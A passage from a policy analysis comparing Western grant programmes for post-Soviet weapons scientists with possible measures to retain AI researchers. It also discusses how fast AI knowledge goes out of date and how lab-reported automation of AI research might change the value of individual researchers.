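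*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports the best-known survey of Russian scientists' intentions, which covered 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among the others, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball.

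The gap does not show how many people the grants kept at home. Western funders chose whom to support, and scientists who applied for Western money may already have been less willing to work for those states. The scientists were also describing what they might do, and few of those who would "consider" such a job would have received an offer. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear weapons specialists who worried Western governments most. The State Department programme that supported the center also paid for the survey, which was partly an evaluation of that programme.

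A different grant programme provides stronger evidence on cause and effect. In 1993 the financier George Soros's foundation gave more than 26,000 former Soviet scientists $500 each, about a year's salary. Applicants needed at least three publications since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared people just above and below this cutoff, who were probably very similar apart from the money.

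The grant more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the limit published, and it kept some of them from leaving science. But it seems to have reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. A second grant, of $1,000 for the research teams of the top scientists, appears to have made emigration easier, probably because the team leaders kept publishing, which kept them attractive to foreign employers. A government that gives AI researchers more computing power to keep them at home could also make it easier for them to leave.

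US auditors repeatedly found that officials did not know whether they were paying the right people. In 2001, GAO's *State Department Oversight of Science Centers Program* found that the State Department lacked complete information on how many senior weapons scientists there were and where they worked, and had no access to those at critical institutes under Russia's defence ministry. GAO later examined 97 projects in a similar US Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved did not claim any weapons experience. Some institutes said the money helped them recruit younger scientists.

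Schweitzer (2000) reports in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories for ordinary work such as trading or odd jobs in the cities. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was due to Western money. Knowledge could also spread without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a growing risk from foreign students at Russian institutes and note that Russia closed a course for Iranians in St Petersburg in 1998.

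These programmes were cheap because Soviet scientists were poor. A grant of $500 could change a scientist's plans in 1993, but a comparable sum would not influence an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares. A similar programme for AI would make more sense for people outside the richest labs, such as academics who cannot afford enough computing power for their own work.

### How quickly AI knowledge goes out of date

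If researchers' knowledge loses its value within months, a government needs only a short delay to protect it. jhallard estimates that a model the government obtained from a lab would fall behind the frontier within three months, and might be behind freely available systems within a year. jhallard also puts the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026. On that estimate, a Chinese lab might discover many American methods for itself before a one-year job ban expired.

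These estimates concern models, though, and a researcher's skill may last longer. The exact settings that worked best in last winter's training run could be almost useless to a rival by next winter. A researcher's ability to diagnose a failing run may stay valuable for years, but only if she keeps practising on current models. The Soviet approach of moving specialists to less secret work before releasing them would therefore protect the settings quite well, but it would waste the researcher's time, and she would gradually lose the skill that made her worth keeping.

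No published study appears to measure how fast either kind of knowledge loses value. Labs could provide some evidence by checking how many of their year-old secrets competitors have since discovered, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### Will automated research make individual researchers less important?

The labs' 2026 figures suggest that the automation jhallard described has begun. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) said that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings produced by Anthropic's own models.

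In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was again the company's own measurement, and people still choose its research priorities. More than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

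Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents failed at research judgement, the skill that is hardest to replace.

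The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how many researchers a lab needs. In a study that MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Anthropic's 26% is a better measure, though even that leaves most of the work to people. If the figure represented a share of staff time, and that work no longer needed any human attention, the same staff could do:

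1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as much

That would be a large gain, but the lab would still need about three-quarters of its staff to produce what it does now. It would need somewhat more than that, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

Automation might make the remaining researchers harder to replace. If one person with thousands of AI agents can do the work of a former team, a rival with enough computing power and good models of its own would gain more by hiring that person. A government would then have more reason to keep a few dozen people than to keep hundreds. If AI systems eventually make the important research decisions too, the government would gain more by protecting the model weights than by restricting the staff.

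This uncertainty makes long service obligations risky. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who accepted a ten-year obligation in 2026 would still owe eight years of service then. If OpenAI met its target, the government might be keeping her for a skill it no longer needed. If progress stalled, she could be one of the few experienced researchers it had.
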